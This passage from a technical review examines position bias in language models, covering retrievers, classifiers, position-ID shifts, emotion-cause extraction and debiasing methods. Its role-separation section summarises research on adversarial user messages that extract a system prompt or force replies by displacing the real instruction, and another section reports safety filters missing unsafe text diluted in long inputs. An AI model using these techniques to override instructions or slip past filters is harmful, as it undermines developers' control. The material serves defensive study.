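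Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 actual retrieval errors, found signs of position bias in two, and attributed 33 to long documents. This suggests that position is seldom the main problem. In the paper's most striking result, retrievers ranked the document with the answer above the other document in fewer than 10% of pairs. That result does not isolate the effect of position, because the other document was also shorter and repeated the subject's name.

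The texts in each pair have the same length and wording, so neither length nor query difficulty can explain the preference. The early position of answers in MS MARCO is a plausible source for the retrievers trained on it, but the test doesn't show where the preference came from.

### Long inputs and current models

Classifiers face a similar problem when one short passage in a long document decides the label. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They took 177 short passages with known labels for things such as sentiment, urgency and hardware faults, and placed each at different points in 1,800 tokens of unrelated office notices, so every document had the same length and nearly the same share of relevant text.

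They compared the released model with two versions they fine-tuned. They trained the first almost entirely on short texts without filler. The second version's training data also included 761 copies of such texts placed at random points in office notices. With a window large enough to fit the whole document, the three models had the following accuracies:

| Version of Laya | Passage at the start | Passage after 100 tokens |
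|---|---|---|
| Released | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Fine-tuned on short texts | 81.9% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuned on short and long texts | 84.2% | 74.0% |

Khan and T suggest that the first two versions respond to the document as a whole, and so treat a text made up mostly of notices as unremarkable. That can't be the full explanation, because the passage's position would then make no difference. In 400-token documents with the same amount of filler, the version trained on short texts was right 36% of the time when the passage came after 100 tokens and 70% when it came last.

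The training data may also explain the loss. In short texts without filler, the relevant passage always starts at the first token, so the model may have learned to expect it there. Training on passages at random positions reduced the loss from 47 points to 10, which fits this explanation, but it also taught the model to ignore office notices. Training a version with notices only after the passage would separate the two effects.

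Larger language models also show positional preferences without fine-tuning on the task. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave Llama-3-8B numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They kept each list at 1,500 tokens, with a quarter of it harmful, and placed the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third. On collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, recall was highest for the first third and lowest for the last.

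This could reflect how the model writes its answer as well as how it reads the list. The prompt asked for the numbers in ascending order, so a model that stops too soon misses the late sentences even if it has recognised them. Asking for the numbers in descending order would test this. The harmful sentences also filled about three quarters of their third of the list, so the results may not apply to a single harmful sentence in a long conversation.

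In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) changed one sentence of a Wikipedia text by adding a negation, replacing a name or swapping "and" with "or". Seven language models then rated how similar the changed text was to the original, from 0 to 100. To separate the effect of position from that of length, the researchers compared mirrored arrangements. For example, they compared a ten-sentence text with two sentences before the changed one and seven after it to a ten-sentence text with seven before and two after.

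GPT-4o and Gemma 4, an open model from Google, penalised early changes more than late ones, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points on average. The difference was at most about one point for the other five models, which include Claude 5 Sonnet and three versions of GPT-5.6. GPT-4o's scores for the first and last positions differed by up to 16.5 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's scores barely varied between individual positions. The newer OpenAI models were much less sensitive to position than GPT-4o on this task, though the texts had at most 19 sentences.

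The models in these last two studies were not trained on the researchers' labels, so their preferences are not evidence that they learned a shortcut from a skewed task.

### Length, repetition and coherence

Longer input is the easiest confound to remove, since a researcher can keep the total length fixed and vary only the position. Khan and T also measured the effect of length directly. When the passage was 100 tokens from the start, lengthening the document from 400 to 2,000 tokens did not reduce accuracy in any version of Laya. With the passage at the end, accuracy fell from 83% to 59% in the version trained on short and long texts. The added text reduced accuracy only when it came before the passage, although a few of the longest documents also slightly exceeded the window.

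Truncation can look like a strong position effect. By default, Laya truncates its input to 512 tokens, including the question and answer options. When the passage was cut off entirely, the released model answered correctly 26.4% of the time, about the same as random guessing (27.0%). Its average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had received the passage. Researchers therefore have to check that the moved text still reaches the model.

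Lengthening an input usually also dilutes the relevant text, making it a smaller share of the whole. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated dilution from length in tests of safety filters, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. They either surrounded an unsafe passage with harmless Wikipedia text or repeated the passage until it filled the input. As inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe inputs that the filters caught fell from 76% to 25% with harmless text, but only from 85% to 68% with repetition, so dilution seems to account for most of the loss. These results don't measure the effect of position, because the harmless-text figures are averages over five depths at which the unsafe passage was placed.

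Repetition is an imperfect control because it gives the filter many chances to detect the same passage. In the test by Ben Amor and colleagues, it also creates inputs unlike ordinary text. They report scores for the tenth copy of a sentence and for the sentence on its own, but these two inputs differ in length and repetition as well as position. Comparing the first and tenth copies within the same ten-copy input would hold length and repetition constant for models that read in both directions, but not for left-to-right models, where the tenth copy has nine copies before it and the first has none.

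Replacing the repeated copies with neutral filler avoids repetition, but the choice of filler affects the score. With 800 tokens of filler, the released version of Laya averaged 57% across positions with encyclopedic sentences, 52% with office notices and 42% with passages from other classification tasks. A fair test uses the same filler at every position and repeats the comparison with several kinds of filler.

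Broken coherence is the hardest of the three confounds to remove, because moving a sentence always changes the sentences around it. The swapped emotion-cause documents are especially vulnerable, since the sentence after a clause helps mark it as a cause. Swapping two clauses that are neither the cause nor the emotion would show how much the disruption alone lowers performance. Another check would be to run the swapped documents through an extraction model that receives no position information. Hofstätter and colleagues measured the disruption in a similar way with their rotated SQuAD passages.

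Aksoy and colleagues varied coherence directly by placing the changed sentence among sentences from an unrelated article, where it has little to contradict. Gemma 4's preference for late changes shrank. GPT-4o's positional preference shrank for negations and reversed direction for the other two kinds of change. Some of these models' apparent sensitivity to position therefore depends on how the sentence relates to the text around it.

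## Shifting or removing the position signal

Moving text usually changes its neighbours or the length of the input. Researchers can avoid both problems by leaving the text unchanged and altering only the position IDs, the numbers a transformer uses to track each token's position. The table shows three such changes to a six-token input.

| | Start marker | Translate | this | : | Good | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
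| Ordinary IDs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| All shifted by 100 | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 |
| Gap of 100 before "Good" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 104 | 105 |
| Withheld | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A uniform shift keeps the order of the tokens and all the distances between them, so "Good" is still three places after "Translate". A gap keeps the order and the distances on each side of it, but "Good" is now 103 places after "Translate". Withholding the position IDs keeps only the words, although some models can recover the order in other ways.

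Shifting every position by k has no effect under a purely relative encoding, because (m + k) − (n + k) = m − n, but inserting a gap between positions does. With ALiBi, a gap of 64 lowers every attention score across it by 64 times the slope of the attention head. The reduction is 32 in the steepest of eight heads, which leaves almost no attention across the gap, and 0.25 in the shallowest, which reduces the weight of tokens beyond the gap by about a fifth relative to nearer ones. Both changes can affect a model with absolute embeddings, since both alter its position vectors.

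### Shifting the whole input

In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) shifted the position IDs in four families of models with absolute embeddings: RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT. One test used 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how often a model assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability. As the shift grew, scores fell sharply in every family except RoBERTa. For more than 70% of the sentences, GPT-2 assigned the highest probability when there was no shift.

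They also gave OPT models questions from six tasks. Shifting the starting position lowered accuracy by 2% to 40% on most tasks when the prompt included five worked examples, and by more when it included none. Accuracy fell further in larger models. But for many prompts, accuracy was highest at a starting position other than zero, so the shift made the models erratic as well as less accurate.

This test introduces a gap in the position IDs between the first special token and the rest of the text. Sinha and colleagues left that token at its usual ID because scores were much lower when they moved it too. They write that their method does not apply to relative encodings. That is true of a uniform shift, but the version they used would change the distances between the first token and the others in a relative encoding.

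In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of shifting and removing the position signal in 33 public language models, without fine-tuning them. The tasks included copying words, adding two numbers and looking up a value in a list. When they shifted all position IDs by 256, the twelve models with absolute embeddings lost 13 to 52 percentage points of accuracy. The accuracy of the 21 models with rotary or ALiBi encodings changed by at most 0.03 points.

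Leaving a gap in positions between the opening part of the prompt and the rest changed the answers under all three encodings. A gap of 64 positions changed accuracy by up to 44 points. Across models and gap sizes, the change was statistically significant in 63 of 64 tests of rotary models and 19 of 20 tests of ALiBi models.

Rounding can break the rule that a uniform shift has no effect on relative encodings. In bf16, a 16-bit number format, the ALiBi models lost 28 to 36 points at a shift of 1,024. Their software calculates each penalty from a token's absolute position, which is mathematically equivalent to using the distance but causes larger rounding errors at higher positions.

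### Unfamiliar IDs

Performance can drop after a shift even if the model has not learned a positional shortcut. A model with learned absolute embeddings may have been trained little on the new position IDs, or on text that starts at those positions.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, found such a problem in ordinary text classifiers. Programs that process several texts at once add padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. The model ignores the padding, but if the padding comes before the text and counts towards the position IDs, it raises every token's ID. A ten-token text gets IDs 118 to 127 when padded to 128 tokens, and 30 to 39 when padded to 40.

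Varying the amount of padding in this way changed 20% of the labels from GPT-2-type classifiers. It changed none from Qwen3, which also had padding on the left but uses rotary encodings, and none from BERT, which had padding after the text. The tasks included classifying film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic. The amount of padding is unrelated to either, so a learned link between position and label is unlikely to explain the changes.

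Kasa and colleagues also trained models with position IDs that counted the padding, then numbered the words from zero at test time. Accuracy fell by up to 9.88 points. When they used the same numbering in training and testing, the two schemes had average accuracies within a fraction of a point of each other, so the loss came from switching between them.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned 15 pretrained GPT-2 models and then switched the numbering. Changing the padding now altered only one label in 29,463, but five of the models had begun to give every text the same label. To show that a model is robust, researchers therefore need to check that its predictions are accurate and vary between texts, as well as stable under a shift.

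Sinha and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they fine-tuned models on three small classification tasks, training at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300 and testing each model at all four. Scores were lower when the training and test shifts differed. But models trained and tested at the same non-zero shift also did worse than those trained and tested at zero, so the mismatch in fine-tuning explains only part of the drop. Pretraining probably prepared the models better for texts that start at the usual position.

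Sinha and colleagues call these effects position shortcuts, but every example in a given training set had the same shift, so the shift could not help a model choose between labels. The models learned to process text at particular position IDs, which is different from learning that the answer is in a particular place.

A control model can help show whether a performance drop after shifting position IDs comes from a positional shortcut or from unfamiliar IDs. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on answers in a single position and another on answers in many positions, then apply the same shift to both. If performance drops equally in both, unfamiliar IDs are the likely cause. Training with randomly chosen position IDs would make the test IDs familiar. Errors can also help identify a shortcut, which should lead the model to a specific wrong choice, such as whatever text now has the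 favoured IDs.

### System instructions and user text

A gap in the position IDs was central to *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how chat models distinguish their instructions from other text. Chat programs usually join a system message, in which a developer sets the task, and a user message into one input. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with rotary encodings, to follow only the system message and treat the user message as material to work on.

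The initial training set had about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions. In one example, the system message is an instruction to classify whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user message is "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply is "Hypothetical".

The model first learned a shortcut based on the type of task. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the two messages, its replies hardly changed. They therefore added training examples with swapped contents, in which the correct reply still followed the system message. The model could no longer identify the instruction by the type of task, but it could still use position, because the instruction always came at the start of the system message.

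To test whether the new model relied on this cue, they used a system message that asked whether the user message contained a password. The user message tried to make the model reply with an unrelated word instead of "Yes" or "No". The model initially handled all of these cases correctly. Wang and colleagues then moved the instruction away from the beginning in three ways:

- *Inserted sentences.* They put general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the instruction. Accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertions, then declined slowly as they added more.
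- *Empty tokens.* They put meaningless tokens, such as line breaks, between the opening tokens and the instruction.
- *Shifted position IDs.* They left the text unchanged but gave the instruction IDs further from those of the opening tokens.

With empty tokens and shifted IDs, the model also followed the instruction less and less as the distance grew.

The position-ID test isolates distance best because it leaves the words, their order and the number of tokens unchanged. Inserted sentences add instructions that compete with the real one, and even empty tokens lengthen the input and can attract attention. Shifting the IDs works on Llama 3 because the opening tokens keep theirs, which creates a gap. Shifting them too would have no effect under a rotary encoding. The user message has to shift with the instruction to preserve their order, so the distance between those two need not change.

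Wang and colleagues conclude that the model treats the text nearest the beginning as the instruction and gives everything after it equal status. If so, an inserted remark takes the place of the real instruction, which then has no priority over the user message. Two other results fit this explanation. The same remarks usually did much less harm after the instruction than before it, and training on examples with remarks before the instruction reduced the problem.

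The test with shifted IDs shows that distance affects the fine-tuned model, but not how much of the effect comes from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that gaps also harmed rotary models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. Applying the same gap to a model trained with instructions at many distances from the start would show how much the training data contributed.

### A gap as a remedy

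Wang and colleagues suggest that models fall back on shortcuts because the ordinary format marks the boundary between the two messages too weakly. Their remedy is to put a fixed gap in the position IDs at that boundary, both in training and in use. If the last system token has ID k and the gap is d, the first user token gets ID

k + 1 + d.

Distances within each message stay the same. Of the gaps tried, from 64 to 1,024, a gap of 512 gave the lowest error on validation data for Llama and 256 gave the lowest for Google's Gemma-2-9b, so those values were used.

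The table shows how often models trained on the initial examples resisted four sets of adversarial user messages. Three sets were meant to extract the system message, and the fourth was meant to force a particular reply.

| Test set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, set 1 | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Extraction, set 2 | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
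| Extraction, set 3 | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Forced reply | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap clearly helped each model on two of the four sets. Llama's other two results could be due to chance, since the five-point fall was about six of 114 messages and the four-point rise was about 20 of 500. Gemma had almost no room to improve on the first two sets. Even with the gap, both models failed at least half of the forced-reply tests.

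These results mainly concern the task-type shortcut, because the models had trained without swapped examples. Wang and colleagues also trained models on the larger set and put general remarks before the instruction. They report that gaps of 256 and 512 both beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four test sets, for Llama and Gemma. The gap only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary password checks, where Llama scored 98% without it and 96% or 97% with it.

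An alternative, training the vectors of the markers that separate the messages, changed no score in the table by more than five points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap works better because it affects every token, whereas a marker appears only at the boundary.

The gap still lets a model use position, but replaces closeness to the beginning, an unreliable cue, with one that the program can guarantee. The new cue may be weaker when the system message is longer than the gap, because tokens within the message can then be as far apart as tokens on opposite sides of the boundary.

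### Changing the positions of clauses

Many emotion-cause models receive each clause's position as a separate input, so researchers can change that input without changing the word order within the clause. Yan and colleagues compared three versions of this input: position relative to the emotion clause, absolute position in the document, and no position.

All four models scored highest with relative positions. With either of the other versions, F1 fell by 50% to 54% for MANN and PAE-DGL and by 20% to 35% for RTHN. KAG, the model that uses common knowledge, lost less.

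If these are relative drops, MANN and PAE-DGL fell to between 33% and 39%, well below the 54% that Ding and Kejriwal reported for their position-only model. In the same paper, an older neural model without position information has an F1 of 72.7%, so the text itself contains enough evidence for a much better score. The drop therefore shows how heavily MANN and PAE-DGL were built around relative position rather than how hard the task is without it.

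Absolute position is a poor substitute for relative position because the emotion clause can be anywhere, so a model has to compare the positions of both clauses to find the pattern. The transformers in RTHN and KAG may have helped those models make this comparison.

Removing the position input may leave some position information behind. PAE-DGL, for example, orders the clauses by their distance from the emotion clause before processing them, so their order is itself a positional cue.

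### What remains without a position encoding

Deleting the position encoding worsens a BERT-type model's predictions far more than a left-to-right model's. Haviv and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts words better. For BERT-type models, perplexity was about 4 with learned position embeddings and 147 without them. For the largest left-to-right models, it was 13.05 with them and 13.10 without.

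The left-to-right models can recover position because of the causal mask. Suppose that an attention head gives equal weight to a token and everything before it, and that the start marker has the value 1 and all other tokens have the value 0. The head's output at the i-th token is then

1/i,

which is 0.5 at the second token and 0.2 at the fifth. Later layers can use this number as a position signal.

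Haviv and colleagues tested whether real models contain such a signal by training small classifiers to predict a token's absolute position from its internal vector. For the model without position encodings, the predictions were no better than chance at the first layer but clearly better than chance within four layers. By the middle layers, they were about as accurate as those for a model with learned position embeddings. The model also used word order. Shuffling the words before a token raised the average loss in predicting that token from about 4 to about 11.

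The mask can convey position only if the input tokens are not all identical. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) proves that if they are all identical, a model without positional encodings produces the same output at every position, because averaging identical values gives the same result however many there are.

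Position information can also pass from one layer to another. Some recent language models use no position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole input, but alternate them with layers that mix only nearby tokens. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how the local layers reveal distance. If a local layer averages the last 64 tokens, its outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of them, while outputs 32 places apart share only half. For unrelated tokens and a window of w, the expected similarity of two outputs at distance d is about

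1 − d/w

until the windows no longer overlap. The next layer can then use similarity as a measure of distance. Dawes and colleagues found this pattern in trained models, even when the local layers had no position encodings either.

Deleting the encoding from a model that was trained with it creates another unfamiliar input. Gelberg and colleagues therefore kept training their model after removing its rotary encodings. After 14,000 steps with the encodings and 2,000 without them, it predicted text as well as a model that had kept them for all 16,000 steps. Without the further training, a test could not separate the effect of losing position information from the effect of the sudden change in input.

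A left-to-right model can show a positional preference even without position encodings, as did the TinyLlama retriever that Yu and colleagues trained this way. In a BERT-type model, deleting the encodings removes word order along with any positional shortcut, so a fall in accuracy could come from losing either one. Yan and colleagues' test is more precise because it withholds only the positions of whole clauses and preserves the order of words within each one.

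## When position is real evidence

Position can also be real evidence of meaning. In "Great food but the service was bad", swapping "great" and "bad" reverses the opinion of both the food and the service, although the words stay the same. Aspect sentiment classification, the task of judging the opinion expressed about one named feature, depends on matching opinion words to the right feature. *Exploiting Position Bias for Robust Aspect Sentiment Classification* (Ma, Zhang and Song, 2021) argues that models for this task should give more weight to words near the feature. In the standard benchmarks, opinion words are usually close to the feature they describe. A model that ignores distance may pick up an opinion about something else.

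### Weighting words by distance

Ma and colleagues multiply each word's vector by a weight. In a sentence of n words with a feature of m words, a word k places from the feature gets the weight

p = 1 − k / (n − m),

and the feature's own words get 1/(n − m). In the example, "bad" has a weight of 0.67 and "great" 0.33 when the feature is "service". When the feature is "food", the weights are 0.17 and 0.83. A second version of the method, called dropout, keeps each word with probability p and otherwise replaces its vector with zeros.

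These weights don't favour any label, so a model that used only position could not tell praise from complaint. In emotion cause extraction, such a model can often find the right clause. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) discusses a similar difference for features such as negation. It argues that many features called spurious are necessary for predicting the label but not sufficient, so training a model to ignore them is the wrong remedy.

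Ma and colleagues tested six models on laptop and restaurant reviews. In the cross-domain test, they trained on one kind of review and tested on the other. The adversarial test used altered reviews from *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2020). In about 80% of the original test examples, every feature has the same sentiment, so a model can be right even if it uses the opinion about a different feature. Xing and colleagues therefore reversed the opinion about the target feature, reversed the opinions about the other features, or added one to three features with the opposite sentiment at the end. This enlarged the laptop test set from 638 to 1,877 examples and the restaurant set from 1,120 to 3,530.

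The table shows accuracy without and with the weights for three of the models. The last row is the score for always answering "positive", calculated from the published label counts.

| Model | Laptops to restaurants | Restaurants to laptops | Adversarial laptops | Adversarial restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 71.0 → 73.0 | 60.6 → 66.3 | 49.5 → 55.5 | 53.3 → 59.0 |
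| LSTM with attention | 71.6 → 72.8 | 62.9 → 68.9 | 51.3 → 58.5 | 58.5 → 64.8 |
| RoBERTa | 83.2 → 83.4 | 77.6 → 79.4 | 73.6 → 75.7 | 79.1 → 79.5 |
| Always "positive" | 65.0 | 53.4 | 47.0 | 55.3 |

Across all six models, the weights raised accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons, by up to 7.2 points. Dropout helped in only about half of the comparisons and lowered RoBERTa's accuracy in all four of its tests. The weights helped weak models most, some of which had barely beaten the constant answer. RoBERTa gained at most 2.2 points from the weights, and even without them it did better than every smaller model did with them.

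The adversarial test also favours the method, because text added at the end of a sentence is usually far from the target feature and the weights suppress it. None of the three changes moves an opinion away from the feature it describes. In a sentence such as "The food, which we waited an hour for in a noisy room, was superb", the weights would favour the wrong word, giving "noisy" 0.31 and "superb" 0.08. Weighting by nearness helps in two kinds of English review, but the tests don't measure how much it harms accuracy when the opinion is far from the feature.

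### Emotion causes in news and conversation

Causes often appear near emotions too, but this varies more between corpora. In the Chinese news benchmark, about 54% of causes are in the clause just before the emotion. Yan and colleagues contrast this with 25–27% in RECCON, a collection of English dialogues. *Recognizing Emotion Cause in Conversations* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) introduced RECCON, which has two parts, one from everyday conversations (DailyDialog) and one from 16 acted dialogues (IEMOCAP).

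The 25–27% figure exaggerates the contrast. It matches the published counts (2,851 of 11,104 in the first part and 183 of 665 in the second) only if the denominator includes every utterance, even neutral ones that have no emotion to explain. The table counts only emotions with annotations. The unit is a clause in the news and an utterance in the dialogues.

| | Chinese news | Everyday dialogues | Acted dialogues |
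|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated emotions | 2,105 | 5,861 | 494 |
| Cause in the unit just before | 56% | 49% | 37% |
| Cause in the same unit | 24% | at least 57% | at least 49% |
| Cause more than three units before | about 3% at most | 13% | 40% |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because an emotion can have several causes. The same-unit figures for the dialogues are minimums because two of the published categories may overlap.

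The unit just before the emotion is therefore a fairly good guess in all three corpora, but it is the best guess only in the news benchmark. Part of the difference arises because an utterance can contain several clauses, so a cause one clause before the emotion may be in the same utterance. The direction of the cue varies less across the corpora. Annotators found only seven causes after the emotion in RECCON, and about 11% of causes in the news benchmark come after it.

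A broader positional cue is more reliable. In *Generation or Judgement?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far causes were from the emotion utterance in three dialogue corpora: RECCON's everyday dialogues, a set from the television series *Friends* (ECF), and a larger set from IEMOCAP (ConvECPE). Between 87.0% and 93.9% of causes were in the emotion utterance or the four before it. By the paper's counts, a candidate in this window was 29 to 74 times as likely to be a cause as one outside it.

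Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to find causes by listing all the emotion-cause pairs in a dialogue, selecting the causes of one emotion, or judging one pair at a time. Restricting the candidates to the window raised F1 in eight of nine comparisons, even though causes outside it counted as missed. The gain was largest where dialogues were long. When the model judged single pairs in ConvECPE, precision rose from 33% to 58% and recall fell from 79% to 57%, raising F1 by 10.6 points. The window removes many false alarms, but the model still has to use the text to choose among the remaining utterances.

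### Stability as the criterion

These cases suggest that a positional cue is safe to use only to the extent that its relation to the label holds across the settings where the model will be used. That is, p(y | z), the probability of label y given position z, should be about the same in each setting. The rule "look at the emotion utterance and the four before it" nearly meets this criterion in the three dialogue corpora, but the rule "choose the unit just before" does not meet it across news and conversation.

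*Competency Problems* (2021) sets a stricter standard for tasks meant to measure language understanding: no feature should predict the label by itself. By that standard, even a perfectly stable cue is a flaw in a test, because a model can use it to score well without understanding the text. The stability criterion is instead suited to building a model that makes few errors in use.

Whether a positional cue is likely to be stable depends partly on why it works. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) warns that correlations without a causal basis often fail to transfer to other domains. A cause usually remains the cause wherever it appears in a story, so its position reflects writing habits that can differ between genres. Nearness has a firmer basis in aspect sentiment, because moving "bad" from the service to the food changes what the sentence means.

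### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turns stability into a training objective. Its example is a classifier that recognises cows in photographs from two countries. If 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other, the difference is a sign that the background is an unreliable cue. Ordinary training mixes the two sets and loses this information.

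Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the data in separate environments, such as countries, genres or sources. It looks for a representation Φ of the input for which a single classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w also minimises R^e(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e.

Here R^e is the average error in environment e. Because this problem is too hard to solve directly, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1:

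minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1} R^e(w · Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

The gradient measures how much the error in one environment would change if the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero if no such change would reduce the error. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model sees only position and must estimate the probability that the unit just before an emotion states its cause. The true rates are 56% in the news and 37% in the acted dialogues, and the two sets are equally large. Ordinary training produces the average, 0.465. With squared error, the gradient in each set is 2 × 0.465 × (0.465 − rate), or about −0.088 for the news and +0.088 for the dialogues. These gradients cancel when added, so ordinary training leaves the estimate there. IRM squares each gradient before adding them, which gives 0.0156. With λ at 100, the penalty is 1.56, about three times the model's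 summed error of 0.50, so training pushes the model to rely less on position.

IRM can only detect differences that are present in its training environments. If causes came just before the emotion equally often in two newspapers, IRM would keep that cue, even if the model were later used on conversations. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRM's main guarantee of generalizing to new environments is also limited to linear models trained in sufficiently diverse environments.

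### IRM on text shortcuts

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compared IRM with ordinary training on three tasks: judging whether book reviews are helpful, sorting news by topic and telling romance films from thrillers. They created shortcuts by inserting a word that depended on the label, inserting a word that depended on a hidden factor that also affected the label, or selecting examples so that the label matched a feature such as text length. Each shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and in the test data it pointed to the wrong answer. The table shows test accuracy with ordinary training, then with IRM.

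| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden factor | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM was better in all nine cases. On data with the same shortcuts as in training, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse, because it gave up cues that still worked there.

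The advantage is less consistent than it appears in the table. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by comparing accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which a developer would not normally have. In their published results from that search, ordinary training beat IRM by 2 to 5 points in all 12 hidden-factor comparisons at the chosen λ, although they state that IRM consistently won. They also note that earlier studies found little benefit from IRM when the environments were naturally occurring genres or domains.

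In a test with actors' names inserted into film reviews, a strong penalty overcorrected. With λ at 100, a name that was linked to negative reviews in training raised accuracy on positive reviews by 5 points. The model had begun to treat the name as a sign of positive sentiment.

The study did not test any positional cue. Its shortcuts were inserted words, star ratings, text length, actors' names, and the gender of people in biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues spread the inserted words throughout the text. The classifier received only the average of the token vectors from a frozen language model, which obscures each word's position. These results therefore don't show whether IRM would stop an extraction model from relying on position.

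### What to measure before keeping a cue

Deciding whether to keep a positional cue requires labelled examples from every setting where the model will be used. These are used to measure how often an item in a given position has the label in each setting, such as how often the clause just before an emotion states its cause. The samples must be large enough to reveal a difference between settings. With 200 emotions from each of two settings, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 10 points, just small enough to detect the 12-point gap between the two parts of RECCON.

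They also need to know what position adds to the text. To find out, they can train one model with the cue and one without it, then compare them in each setting, separately for usual and unusual positions. If the cue adds g points of accuracy in usual positions and costs l points elsewhere, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of examples in usual positions is above

l / (g + l).

In the hypothetical example at the start, the position rule scored 25 points higher than the rule that reads the text when the cause was in the usual position, and 75 points lower when it was elsewhere. The position rule is therefore better overall only if more than 75% of causes are in the usual position. If errors in unusual positions count twice as much, the threshold rises to 86%.

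## Methods for reducing reliance on position, and their costs

Developers can try to stop a model from learning a positional cue that is too unstable to keep. Methods include balanced training sets for retrievers, common knowledge in KAG, gaps between position IDs, and invariant risk minimisation. In question answering, researchers have mostly trained the model alongside a second model that predicts from position alone.

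### Training with a fixed biased model

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) deals with biases that a developer already knows about. The developer first builds a biased model, which uses only the unwanted cue, and freezes it. The main model receives the full text. If p_i is the main model's probability that the answer starts at token i, and b_i is the biased model's, a *product of experts* combines them:

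p̂_i = softmax(log p_i + log b_i) = p_i b_i / Σ_j p_j b_j.

Training reduces the error of the combined prediction p̂ but adjusts only the main model. At test time, the developer drops the biased model and uses p alone.

Suppose a passage has two possible answers, one in the first sentence and one later, and 90% of training answers are in the first sentence. A main model trained alone can reduce its error by favouring the first sentence nine to one. If the biased model supplies those odds, the main model doesn't need to favour either position and can improve the combined prediction p̂ only by using the text. Keeping the biased model at test time would restore the nine-to-one preference.

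The method rests on an assumption. If wording and position are independent once the answer's location is fixed, and no token is favoured in advance, then

P(i | text, position) ∝ P(i | text) · P(i | position).

The biased model supplies the last factor, so the main model learns P(i | text). Real passages satisfy this assumption only roughly, because opening sentences also differ from later ones in content.

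A plain product gives the biased model the same influence on every example. *Learned-Mixin*, from the same paper, multiplies its contribution by a weight g that the model learns to calculate from its own internal representation X of the example:

p̂_i = softmax(log p_i + g(X) · log b_i), with g(X) ≥ 0.

If g falls to zero, the biased model has no effect and the main model can learn the shortcut. Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty in one version, w · H(softmax(g(X) · log b)), where w is a constant and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. Entropy is highest when g is zero, so the penalty pushes g up.

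### The first-sentence case

Ko and colleagues applied both methods to their SQuAD models trained only on first-sentence answers. Their biased model is a count of where the training answers appear. The sentence-level version gives each token the share of training answers that appear in the same sentence position, which here is 1 for tokens in the first sentence and 0 for all others.

The printed formula uses these shares as log b_i without taking their logarithm. The plain product therefore multiplies the odds of a first-sentence token by only e¹, or about 2.7. With Learned-Mixin, g averaged 7.42 during BERT's training, which multiplies the odds by e^7.42, or about 1,670.

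The size of this factor matters because training lowers each wrong token's score in proportion to the probability p̂ gives it. Suppose a passage has 120 tokens, 25 of them in the first sentence, and the main model still gives every token the same probability.

| Training method | Factor for first-sentence tokens | Share of p̂ on later sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No biased model | 1 | 79% |
| Plain product | 2.7 | 58% |
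| Learned-Mixin, g = 7.42 | 1,670 | 0.2% |

With the plain product, the main model still gets most of the original pressure to avoid later sentences. With Learned-Mixin, it gets almost none. The F1 scores on the SQuAD development set fit this calculation:

| Model and training method | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
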